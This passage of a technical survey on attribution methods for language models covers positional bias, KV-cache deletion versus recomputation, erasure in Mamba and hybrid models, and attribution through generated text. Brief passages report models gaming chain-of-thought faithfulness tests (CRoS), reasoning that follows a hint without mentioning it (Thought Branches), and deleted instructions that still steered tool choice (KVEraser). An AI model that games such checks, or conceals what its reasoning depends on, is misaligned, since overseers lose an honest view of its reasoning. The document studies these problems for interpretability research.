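Some of Chowdhury's conclusions go beyond this evidence. He describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth. The formula above does shrink this way, giving about $10^{-26}$ halfway through a text for 24 layers, but his fuller formula, with half of each layer on the residual path, gives about $10^{-4}$. The measured peak was roughly 100 times the trough before training and 1,000 times after, also a much smaller difference than a factorial would suggest. The argument that position encodings are irrelevant at the start of training applies to RoPE but not to ALiBi, whose distance penalty is present from the first step.

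An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so its high gradients at both ends of a text can't mean that the words there are relevant.

### Do profiles survive scrambled words?

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) separated the effect of position from the effect of the words themselves in four trained models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so every word they scored appeared once at each of the ten positions. Even if sentences tend to start with unusual words, for instance, that can't affect how the scores vary by position.

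Their score, layer conductance, works like integrated gradients with a zero baseline, except that it credits the change in the output to the internal state at each position $s$ of a chosen layer $\ell$:

$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_{d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The sum runs over the entries $d$ of the state. Rahimi and colleagues averaged the scores over all words to get one profile per layer. They did this for eight texts and for a copy of one story with its words in random order. The profiles correlated above 0.99 with one another, including those from the scrambled story. All peaked strongly at the most recent positions, and the early layers had a smaller rise at the beginning. Windows of 50 words, tested on two stories, gave the same pattern with a deeper dip in the middle.

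So sentence structure doesn't produce the average profile. But averaging over the words is designed to remove the effect of content on individual scores, so the result doesn't show that this effect is small. A correlation over ten points can also easily be close to 1 if every profile has one very tall peak in the same place.

The last two positions held about 30% to 40% of the importance in early layers (an even spread would give them 20%) and almost all of it in the final layer. The final-layer figure is unavoidable, since the model makes its prediction from the last position's state. By the later layers, that state also holds information from earlier words, so a high score there doesn't mean that the last word itself was important.

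### Position preferences without a causal mask

Position bias also occurs in models without a causal mask. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) found it in two bidirectional models, BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT, which uses RoPE. They trained the models to classify 20-token sequences of punctuation marks or a few repeated words, with labels assigned at random. Neither a token nor its position could help predict the label, so the classifiers performed at about chance level.

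Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in every test sequence. If a method has no position preference, its top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. They measured how far the tokens departed from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, pooling ten training runs with different random seeds. On BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39 to 0.53 across the three datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. On ModernBERT, plain gradients scored 0.05 to 0.66, and in the worst case they heavily favoured the first token. On average, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in two datasets and the same in the third, but it had more bias towards particular tokens in all three.

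An even spread is a debatable standard, because a classifier fitted to random labels may still respond more strongly to some positions, and an attribution method that reflects this is describing the classifier correctly. Disagreement between the methods is better evidence. They were applied to the same trained classifiers, so at least part of the bias must come from the methods or from the different things they measure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help here, since both were close to zero for every method.

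On natural text, an even spread of scores across positions fails as a standard because informative words aren't evenly distributed. Kamp and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models to detect statements about causes. Each positive example contained three such sentences, and they tested all six orders. If the strongest sentence determines the explanation, each position should score highest equally often. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, while ModernBERT's were mostly more even. These biases were far smaller than those on random labels, which suggests that a clear signal in the text can outweigh much of the position bias.

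### A fact about the model or an artefact?

A position profile may accurately describe the model, which would then respond more to changes at the ends of its input. The blank-out results support this reading, since removing a token is a different operation from taking a gradient but gives nearly the same profile. There is also evidence that the position-dependent part of attention affects the model's answers as well as the explanations. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) reports that reducing this part in selected heads of Llama and GPT-J made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples in the prompt, on all five datasets for both models. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.18 in Llama and from 0.40 to 0.35 in GPT-J.

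The other reading is that the profile is an artefact, because people take a high score to mean that a word was relevant to the model, yet the ends of a text can get high scores for reasons unrelated to meaning. Untrained networks, scrambled stories and the ALiBi calculation without words all show this.

The two readings are compatible, and the first is right about gradients and blanking out in the autoregressive models tested so far. The score accurately measures sensitivity, and the mistake is to treat sensitivity as relevance. Attention-only and half-and-half rollout are less accurate, because their profiles don't match the model's measured sensitivity either. We can also infer little from the first reading about how well a model uses information from the middle of a long document. Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury equates these profiles with retrieval accuracy.

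Training data may also matter. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, accuracy was U-shaped across positions only if the training examples had favoured both ends. They suggest that natural text often puts important information at its beginning and end. If so, part of the effect of position in a trained model would reflect where relevant content tends to appear.

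Moving a sentence within the prompt can help show whether its score reflects position or content. If the sentence has a large effect at the end and a small one in the middle, position was part of the reason for the high score. If it has a large effect everywhere, its content probably explains the score. Since moving a sentence also changes which tokens can attend to it, the comparison works best with self-contained items such as Kamp and colleagues' sentences.

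### Subtracting or dividing by the profile

A researcher who wants to compare words at different positions can correct each score $s_p$ with the average score $\bar s_p$ for its position, using either $s_p-\bar s_p$ or $s_p/\bar s_p$. Here the profile is the U-shaped one from the four-token example, and the raw scores are invented:

| Token | Raw score | Profile | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
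| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | +0.08 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | +0.01 | 1.03 |

Token 4 has the highest raw score, but token 3 ranks first after either correction. If these are occlusion scores, removing token 4 still changes the output more than removing token 3 does. The corrected ranking shows which token matters more than is usual for its position, so it can't replace the raw ranking as an account of what the output depended on. Both corrections change only the scores and leave the model as it was. Chowdhury credits Hsieh and colleagues (2024) with a different kind of correction, which subtracted the positional part of attention inside the model and improved the model's use of the middle of the context.

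Subtraction is appropriate if position adds a fixed amount to every score, and division if position scales the effect of the word. Division suits gradients better, because influence is multiplied by another weight at each step along a route. But division also magnifies noise where the profile is low. In Chowdhury's trained model, where the peak is a thousand times as high as the trough in the middle, division magnifies an error in the middle a thousand times as much as an equal error at the peak. Division is also unreliable for scores that can be negative, since their average may be close to zero.

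Either correction can hide a real effect if content and position are correlated in the data. If every prompt ends with a question, for example, the last tokens score highly partly because the model's output depends on the question. A profile computed from those prompts includes this effect, so subtracting the profile makes the question look unimportant. Computing the profile from scrambled text, or by moving each word through every position, avoids this.

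A profile made that way still averages over different kinds of words, which Rahimi and colleagues found have different profiles. In all four models, function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance at the most recent positions than nouns and verbs did, through most of the layers. Nouns, verbs and other content words had a larger share at the beginning. Dividing every score by the same profile would therefore make "the" look too important just before the prediction and a noun too important at the start of the prompt. Separate profiles for the two groups would reduce the error, but each would need enough text to give a stable average at every position.

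## Can a token's effect be removed after later tokens have read it?

Deleting a word from a prompt and running the model again removes everything the word contributed. Many experiments instead intervene after the model has processed part of the prompt. By then, attention has copied some of the word's content into the states of later tokens, and hiding the word leaves those copies in place.

### Three ways to remove "Beats"

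*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". Suppose each word is one token and a BOS token comes first, so that "Beats" isn't the attention sink. A researcher can remove "Beats" in three ways to find out what it contributes.

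The simplest way to remove a token's effect is to delete the token and rerun the model on the remaining text. If "Beats" is deleted from "Beats Music is owned by", the model processes only "Music is owned by", so the state at "Music" and every later state contain no information from "Beats".

The researcher can also delete the word's entry from the key-value cache. After the model processes the first four words, the researcher deletes the keys and values for "Beats", and the model then processes "by". The deletion has to come before "by" because the model predicts the next token when it processes that word. "By" can't attend to "Beats", but it can attend to "Music", whose state the model computed while "Beats" was visible.

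The last option is to block attention from "by" to "Beats". Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. In every head of the chosen layers, the researcher sets one attention score to minus infinity:

$$\ell_{ij}=-\infty\quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{ij}=0,\qquad i=\text{"by"},\ j=\text{"Beats"}$$

| Intervention | States at "Music", "is" and "owned" | How "Beats" can still affect the prediction |
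|---|---|---|
| Delete and recompute | new | it can't |
| Delete the cache entry before "by" | original | through the three words in between |
| Block "by" from "Beats" in all layers | original | through the three words in between |
| Block "by" from "Beats" in some layers | original | through those words, and directly in the other layers |

The two middle rows describe the same computation if the cache deletion keeps the old position indices. Both interventions leave most of the routes open. In a 12-layer model, information can travel from "Beats" to "by" along 1,365 routes, and only 12 of them are direct. A knockout at the last position therefore closes only a small fraction of the routes, although the count doesn't measure how much information each route carries.

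### What does a null result from attention knockout mean?

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject (such as "Beats Music") or the other words, in windows of nine of GPT-2's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

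These drops are good evidence that the last position reads the subject directly in those layers. Copies of the subject's information elsewhere would make the drop smaller, so they can't explain a large one. A small drop is much harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have crossed between the two positions in earlier layers, so they blocked windows of layers instead of single ones. Blocking a window between those two positions doesn't help if the information goes through a third token.

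*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) has an example from a model that reads images and text. The model answers after a colon at the end of the prompt, and its answer depends on a token in the instructions that names a shape.

| Which tokens can't attend to the shape token | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|
| The final colon | 99.7% |
| The tokens in between | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

The two blocks cause drops of 0.3 and 9.4 percentage points when applied separately, but 74.7 when applied together. The first result alone shows only that the colon didn't need to attend to the shape token while the other routes were open, not that the token was irrelevant.

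To measure the token's total effect, a researcher has to hide it from every later position in every layer. Knockout at the last position is better for finding where and when the information enters the prediction.

### At what depth has the information moved on?

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) changed the states of earlier tokens at different depths in four open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. In one test, they asked for the capital of Italy and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt, a form of activation patching. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but not when done in the top third.

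They also replaced the states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors of the same length. On the capitals questions, this did no harm in roughly the top 30% of layers. The noise also replaced the states of the words in between, so the last position must already have held the information needed for the answer. In another test, they froze the earlier tokens, so that all higher layers attended to their states from one fixed layer. This did no harm when the fixed layer was about halfway up or higher.

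The layer after which earlier tokens stop mattering depends on the task. On sums with single-digit numbers, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. When Mistral-7B had to find answers in a passage, even freezing lowered accuracy unless it began at layer 30 of 32.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-layer model that had learned during training to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. They zeroed the phrase's cached keys and values in different sets of layers. Zeroing them in the first layer prevented the switch, however many of the following layers they also zeroed, while zeroing only late layers had no effect. As they extended the late block to earlier layers, the phrase's effect weakened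 gradually until layer 17.

The phrase was at the end of the prompt, so its ninth token was the last position. From layer 28 onward, corrupting any of the first eight tokens had little effect on the switch, while corrupting the ninth stopped it entirely. A perturbation at that depth would give eight of the nine tokens a score near zero, although the switch depends on the phrase they form. A zeroed key still receives some attention, but this can't explain the difference between early and late layers.

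### Deleting a cache entry against recomputing

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Positions Are Not Facts*. They gave three models a series of records followed by an update, and asked about both the present and the past. In one example, the records state that Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. The update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The historical question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

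After the model had processed everything, Zhou and colleagues hid the outdated record, which in this example named Mignola as the creator. They then left the later states alone, recomputed them with the record hidden and all positions fixed, or moved them up to close the gap. The table gives accuracy on 600 historical questions.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Record hidden | Hidden, later states recomputed | Hidden, gap closed |
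|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

For Qwen3-32B, hiding the record lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while hiding it and recomputing the later states lowered accuracy by 52.2. In all three models, hiding alone captured about a quarter of the record's effect, so an attribution study that deleted cache entries would have understated the record's importance by a factor of about four. Closing the gap in token positions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the loss came from the content of the later states, not their positions.

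Recomputing also improved the answers to questions about the present, from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The leftover information had been interfering with them.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger failures, but not all of them show that the deleted text still affected the model. In the simplest test, the researchers put two sentences in a long text, each giving a different number for the same keyword. They deleted the first sentence from the cache, shifted the later entries and asked for the number. Llama-3.1-8B was right every time after full recomputation and at most 3% of the time after deletion. But when they inspected Qwen3-8B's errors, the usual wrong answer was the correct number along with others that appeared in neither sentence. Those errors show that editing the cache disrupted the model's output, but not that the deleted number still influenced it.

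Their tests with natural text are better evidence of leakage. They inserted a misleading passage into documents for 822 questions and then deleted it from the cache. Qwen3-8B still got 329 questions wrong, and in 51% of those cases its answer came from the deleted passage. In another test, the deleted text was a file with instructions to choose the wrong software tool, and the model chose that tool in 53 of 100 cases.

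Other results suggest that a token's effect can be removed. When *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) removed 60% of the answer's tokens from the cache at every layer, all four models failed every question about facts hidden in 4,096-token texts. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), the words around a name helped a model reproduce it by directing attention to it, but did not store the name themselves. In the code-editing test by He and colleagues, described earlier, reusing states that the model had computed with the deleted lines present barely hurt performance once the indices were right.

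These findings are consistent if information about exact strings mostly stays at the strings' own positions, while information about relations and instructions spreads to later tokens. No study has tested this difference directly, so researchers can't yet assume that cache deletion is a good substitute for recomputation on a new task.

### Why prompt order matters

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves that if a prompt has a document followed by a question, the causal mask keeps the document's states the same whatever the question is.

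Suppose a prompt contains a lease followed by the question "When does it end?" Occluding "end" can't change how the model processed the lease, so the score measures only how the word affects what the model retrieves from the finished lease states. If the question comes first, "end" can influence every state in the lease, and the score includes that influence too. The two scores measure different things, so a difference between them doesn't mean that the model treats the word as more important in one prompt than in the other.

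In "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" can't reflect that the question is about the owner, because "is owned by" comes later. Geva and colleagues translated the states at the last word of each subject into vocabulary tokens and found that, in the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 were related to the subject. The right answer was rarely near the top. In cases where attention later extracted it, its average rank at the subject was about 1,000. The model seems to collect many facts about the subject and select one only after processing the rest of the prompt.

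In GPT-2, this collecting depended mainly on the early feed-forward networks. Cancelling their updates cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers matter more in Qwen-based models. In both cases, influence still runs from earlier tokens to later ones.

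In BERT, a question at the end can also change the document's states, which it can't do in an autoregressive model. A difference in question scores between the two can therefore come from how the question exerts its influence, as well as from other differences between the models.

### Models with a running state

Some autoregressive models keep no separate entry for each past token. They fold the text into a running state of fixed size, which each new token updates:

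$$M_t=M_{t-1}A_t+b_t$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains and how its parts mix, and $b_t$ adds the new content. Mamba, the best-known family of this type, also applies a short convolution before each update that mixes each token with the few tokens just before it.

A researcher can't delete just one token from this state, because the state doesn't store tokens separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found that methods for blocking a single path are harder to apply to Mamba than activation patching is, and they adapted knockout by blocking a token's influence on all later tokens at once.

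*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) instead blocked the effect of one token on another, a single pair at a time. Mamba's update can be rewritten so that each earlier token contributes a separate term to each later output, much like an attention weight, and the term for the chosen pair was set to zero. On 672 facts, blocking the subject from the last position lowered the probability of the answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, with the largest drops somewhat past the middle of the network. Only GPT-2 depended strongly on the first position, as expected if Mamba has no attention sink.

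This version of knockout has the same limitation as the original, since the subject's content still reaches the words in between. The convolution can also mix a token into its neighbours before the blocked step. Moreover, a change in the model's output may not mean that information was lost. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's own contribution in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, and they have no explanation for this.

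Hybrid models combine both kinds of memory. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, Ramesh (2026) studied Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with 20 recurrent layers and seven attention layers. Each of 40 test prompts contained a made-up record for the model to forget, followed by other text. In all 40 cases, masking the record in the attention layers stopped the model from repeating it. Instructing the model to forget the record failed in 33 cases.

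The masked record still left a trace. Ramesh measured the probability the model assigned to the correct value in reply to three fixed questions. Using these probabilities to distinguish masked prompts from prompts that had never contained the record gave an AUC of 0.740, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With a threshold set in advance, the test detected the record in 12 of the 40 masked prompts and gave a false alarm in three of the 40 that never had it. The sample is small and the records are artificial, but the 95% interval for the AUC, 0.695 to 0.809, excludes chance.

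Could the researcher subtract the record from the running state? Ramesh saved the difference that the record made immediately after the model had processed it, carried this difference through the later updates and subtracted it at the end. If plus and minus signs mark the runs with and without the record, the difference $\Delta_t$ between their states changes as follows:

$$\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}A_t^{+}+F_t,\qquad F_t=M_{t-1}^{-}(A_t^{+}-A_t^{-})+(b_t^{+}-b_t^{-})$$

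The term $F_t$ appears because later tokens produce different updates if the record came before them. For example, suppose the state just after the record's position is 2 in the run with the record and 1 in the run without it, so the saved difference is 1. The next token then adds 1 in the run with the record and 0 in the run without it, which makes the states 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 gives 2, but the correct state is 1. The subtraction is exact only if all these extra differences cancel out by the end.

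In the trained model, subtraction removed little of the record's effect. After 4,096 further tokens, the record still accounted for a difference of 4.5% of the state's size, and subtracting the original difference, carried forward through those tokens, reduced this only to 4.4%. Nearly all of what remained had come from the record's influence on later updates. Subtracting the original difference without carrying it forward increased the total to 27.5%.

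The subtraction was more useful for the 40 test prompts, which had at most 1,024 tokens after the record. Adding it to masking lowered the AUC from 0.740 to 0.519, so most of the trace left by masking was in the recurrent layers. The main copy was in the attention layers, since masking alone cut the record's average boost to the log probability of the correct value from 3.24 nats per token to 0.49. Masking only attention in a hybrid model can therefore remove most of a record's effect and still miss a smaller copy in the running state.

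### When is erasure exact?

In an ordinary transformer, the states before the deleted text remain valid, so erasing the text exactly requires recomputing everything after it. Ramesh did the equivalent for the hybrid model by restoring a checkpoint from just before the record and running the remaining text again. In all 80 prompts, including 40 used for calibration, every stored value and next-token score that Ramesh compared matched those of a run without the record. Rerunning the text was also faster than the subtraction, taking 1.32 milliseconds per token instead of 9.4. The rerun did not change later messages, even if the record had influenced what the model wrote in them.

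Recomputing only part of the text works poorly. When Li and colleagues recomputed the 15% of the text just after the deleted sentence, Llama-3.1-8B answered 22% to 31% of the number questions correctly. Their own method trains a small add-on to the model that produces replacement keys and values to counteract the deleted text. It matched full recomputation on those questions and came close on natural text. But it imitates the output of a clean run while the later states keep their old content, so it can't show what those states contain. For the short prompts in most attribution studies, full recomputation takes little compute anyway.

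A model can also be designed so that deletion is exact. *Memory as a cache* (2026) trained small models in which tokens can attend only within their own block of text, so deleting a block leaves no copies of its content in the others. This restriction raised the average prediction loss by 0.156 nats per token. Almost all of the increase came from rare words that had occurred in an earlier block, because the models could no longer look them up. The loss on those words rose by 1.34 nats.

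For models with a running state, the only exact deletion without a rerun comes from image classification. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) presents a classifier for lung scans with one Mamba block that reads the image patches in both directions. A patch can affect the block's output along five paths. Deleting it exactly depends on removing it before the convolution and giving its position no weight in the final readout. Parveen and Zia proved that closing the path through the step size, which controls how strongly a patch updates the state, is neither necessary nor sufficient, although researchers usually treat the step size as the part that selects information.

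In tests on 15 trained models, changing the contents of the hidden patches didn't change the output at all when both conditions held. Otherwise, the output's raw scores moved by as much as 4.1 to 6.7. The guarantee requires the set of hidden patches to stay fixed. An earlier version of the model selected the set itself, and replacing the hidden patches with empty air made it reopen all of them.

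## What is being explained when the model's own output is part of its input?

Recomputing everything after a deleted word removes the word from the model's internal states, but not from the text the model has already written. If the start of the answer depends on the deleted word and the researcher keeps that text in the input, the rest of the answer can still reflect information from the word.

### Score the old answer or let the model write a new one?

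The probability of an answer with $T$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y_{1:T}\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\dots\times p(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

The answer tokens before $y_t$ are its generated prefix, written $y_{<t}$. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have?" and the model answers "3 + 4 = 7". A researcher changes the 3 in the prompt to a 5, keeps the old answer and scores it again. The probabilities below are invented.

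| Answer token | Probability with the original prompt | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| + | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.80 to 0.009, almost entirely because of its first token. The probability of the 7 hardly changes, since "3 + 4 =" still comes before it. A researcher who scored only the 7 would conclude that the 3 in the prompt barely mattered.

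If the model answers anew, it will probably write "5 + 4 = 9". The probability that an answer of this length ends in some token $v$ is an average over all the prefixes the model might write:

$$P(y_T=v\mid x')=\sum_{y_{<T}}p(y_{<T}\mid x')\,p(v\mid x',\,y_{<T})$$

The score for the 7 in the old answer uses the last factor for only one prefix, which the model would now write less than 1% of the time.

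Scoring the whole old answer can instead overstate the effect of a perturbation. If the researcher swaps the 3 and the 4 in the prompt, the model may write "4 + 3 = 7". The old wording becomes much less likely, although the result is the same. Regenerating the answer avoids both errors, but it requires many runs and a rule for deciding which answers count as the same. If about half of 100 runs give the same answer as before, that share has a standard error of five percentage points.

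*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how text a model has already written can preserve the influence of something removed from the prompt. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

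We can't credit the whole rise to the hint, because the reasoning was selected for ending in the hinted answer and would favour that answer even without the hint. But whatever caused the rise, leaving the reasoning in place during an occlusion study is a problem because the text already points to the answer.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, argues that an attribution score for generated text is ambiguous until the researcher specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

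- the **score**, such as the log probability of a token;
- the **conditioning**, meaning what stays fixed;
- the **output** to explain;
- the **process** that generates it, here left to right;
- the features **eligible** to receive credit.

Three combinations cover most work on autoregressive models.

| Setting | Score | What stays fixed | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
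| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | generated prefix | prompt |
| Span-level | $\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x)$ | whole answer | prompt |

In Nguyen's example, the model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and answers "Le chien est noir". In the local setting, integrated gradients give most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. In the prompt-conditioned setting, they give most of it to "black". "Le chien est" is still in the input, but it no longer changes along the path from the baseline. In the span-level setting, the method would explain the whole French sentence.

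Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to treat a score on the generated prefix as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a summary names a person who isn't in the source document, and integrated gradients attribute the name mostly to the preceding words of the summary. A user who concludes that the source had no influence commits this fallacy, because the scores show only which tokens helped predict the name, and some of those tokens may themselves have come from the source.

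The argument is conceptual, with one illustrated sentence and no measurements. The distinction is sound, and stating the five elements takes a researcher almost no effort. But the proposed remedy for the summary is incomplete. Nguyen recommends holding the summary fixed up to the invented name and giving credit only to the source. In the apple example, that calculation gives the 3 almost no credit for the 7. If the source led the model to write a misleading sentence, and that sentence led to the invented name, the new score would miss the source's influence too.

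The span-level setting has the same limitation. Nguyen writes that a prompt token can affect later answer tokens through earlier ones. However, the recommended test changes the prompt and rescores the original answer, so the earlier answer tokens can't change. The result is the sum of the direct effects on each answer token, without the indirect ones. Nguyen recognises that regenerating the answer would test a different contract, but none of the three autoregressive settings regenerates it.

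Nguyen also says that the prefix's credit passes to the prompt tokens once the prefix is fixed. With integrated gradients, this is true only if the researcher rescales the scores. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline, and this difference is usually smaller when the baseline already contains "Le chien est".

Naming the contract settles some apparent disagreements. By Nguyen's classification, Inseq usually explains one next token and can credit the generated prefix, whereas ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) attributes a generated answer to parts of the prompt. Their scores can therefore differ without conflicting. But Nguyen puts ContextCite under the same contract as another method, CAGE, so if those two disagree about a prompt, at least one of them may be wrong.

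### Tracing credit back through the answer

CAGE, short for "Context Attribution via Graph Explanations", tries to include the indirect effects without regenerating anything. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw an arrow to each generated token from every token before it, whether in the prompt or in the answer. An existing attribution method supplies a raw score $s_{ij}$ for the effect of token $j$ on token $i$. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the arrows into each generated token sum to one:

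$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(s_{ik},0)}$$

It then adds up the influence along all paths:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct arrows, $A^2$ the paths through one token in between, and so on. The sum ends because every arrow points forwards.

Take a prompt with two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and an answer with two tokens, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Token $y_1$ draws 0.9 from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$. Token $y_2$ draws 0.8 from $y_1$ and 0.1 from each prompt token. The direct scores for $y_2$ tie $a$ and $b$ at 0.1. With the paths through $y_1$ included, they become

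$$a:\ 0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.82,\qquad b:\ 0.1+0.8\times0.1=0.18$$

This applies attention rollout's calculation to answer tokens instead of layers, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that $y_2$ uses $y_1$ in the same proportions in which $y_1$ drew on the prompt. In the French example, "noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and "chien" comes from "dog", so CAGE would pass some of the credit for "noir" back to "dog". If the prompt contained "cat" instead, the model would write "Le chat est noir", with the same adjective, but if it contained "house", the adjective would be "noire". The effect of "dog" on "noir" therefore depends on what replaces "dog", and a product of two weights can't represent that.

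Setting negative scores to zero loses a different kind of influence. If $b$ makes $y_1$ less likely and $y_1$ makes $y_2$ less likely, then $b$ makes $y_2$ more likely by that route, but CAGE deletes both arrows. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can be informative but drop them because they make the totals unstable. Rescaling also loses the strength of an effect. Raw scores of 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.9 and 0.1, so a token that hardly depended on the prompt passes on as much credit as one that depended on it completely.

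Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their largest average gain, 40%, was on arithmetic problems with unrelated sentences inserted between the real ones. They counted a real sentence as covered if its credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more real sentences than the direct scores did in 17 of 20 comparisons.

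But this measure rewards spreading credit evenly. With three real sentences and two unrelated ones, the accepted range is 0.17 to 0.50. An explanation that gives each of the five sentences 0.20 would get a perfect score even though it doesn't distinguish the real sentences from the unrelated ones.

Their faithfulness tests are more convincing. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% across three sets of results, though a few differences were as small as 0.001. The tests rescore the old output, so they don't show whether the model would have written a different one. The tests also compare CAGE only with direct scores. They leave out surrogate models, which are simpler models that stand in for the original, and Walker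 and Ewetz class ContextCite as one of these.

Walker and Ewetz dropped the assumptions one after another. With all of them in place, perturbation-based scores for Qwen3-8B on a set of multi-step questions got 0.186 on one faithfulness measure, where lower is better. Dropping the rescaling raised this to 0.212, and also allowing negative scores raised it to 0.214, so rescaling accounted for nearly all of the difference. For a second base method, which multiplies attention by integrated gradients, dropping the rescaling slightly improved the result, from 0.351 to 0.346, although Walker and Ewetz write that it consistently made results worse.

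### Cutting reasoning short, adding mistakes and resampling

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so information can travel through a lot of generated text. Researchers edit this text to see which parts matter. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of the standard tests in 2023. They stopped the reasoning early and asked for the answer, removed steps, or inserted a mistake and let the model write the rest.

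*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions behind these tests. Stopping the reasoning early or removing steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting a mistake tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A model that corrects the mistake scores low on the second test even if it couldn't have solved the problem without reasoning. Some studies combine these edits. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and cuts all the steps after it, so a change in the answer can come from the error or from the missing steps.

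A model trained to do well on these tests can look more dependent on its reasoning by reasoning less carefully. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for changing their answer when their reasoning was cut short often never derived the answer explicitly. They wrote 350 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding models for changing their answer after an inserted mistake cut the share of exploratory steps from 80% to 31%, and the share of texts with any self-correction from 18% to 12%.

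The alternative is resampling: go back to the start of a sentence, let the model write something else there and continue to a new answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared this with forced early answers. Let $A$ be the final answer when the model continues after sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ the final answer when it writes a different sentence $T_i$ instead. The importance of the sentence is

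$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

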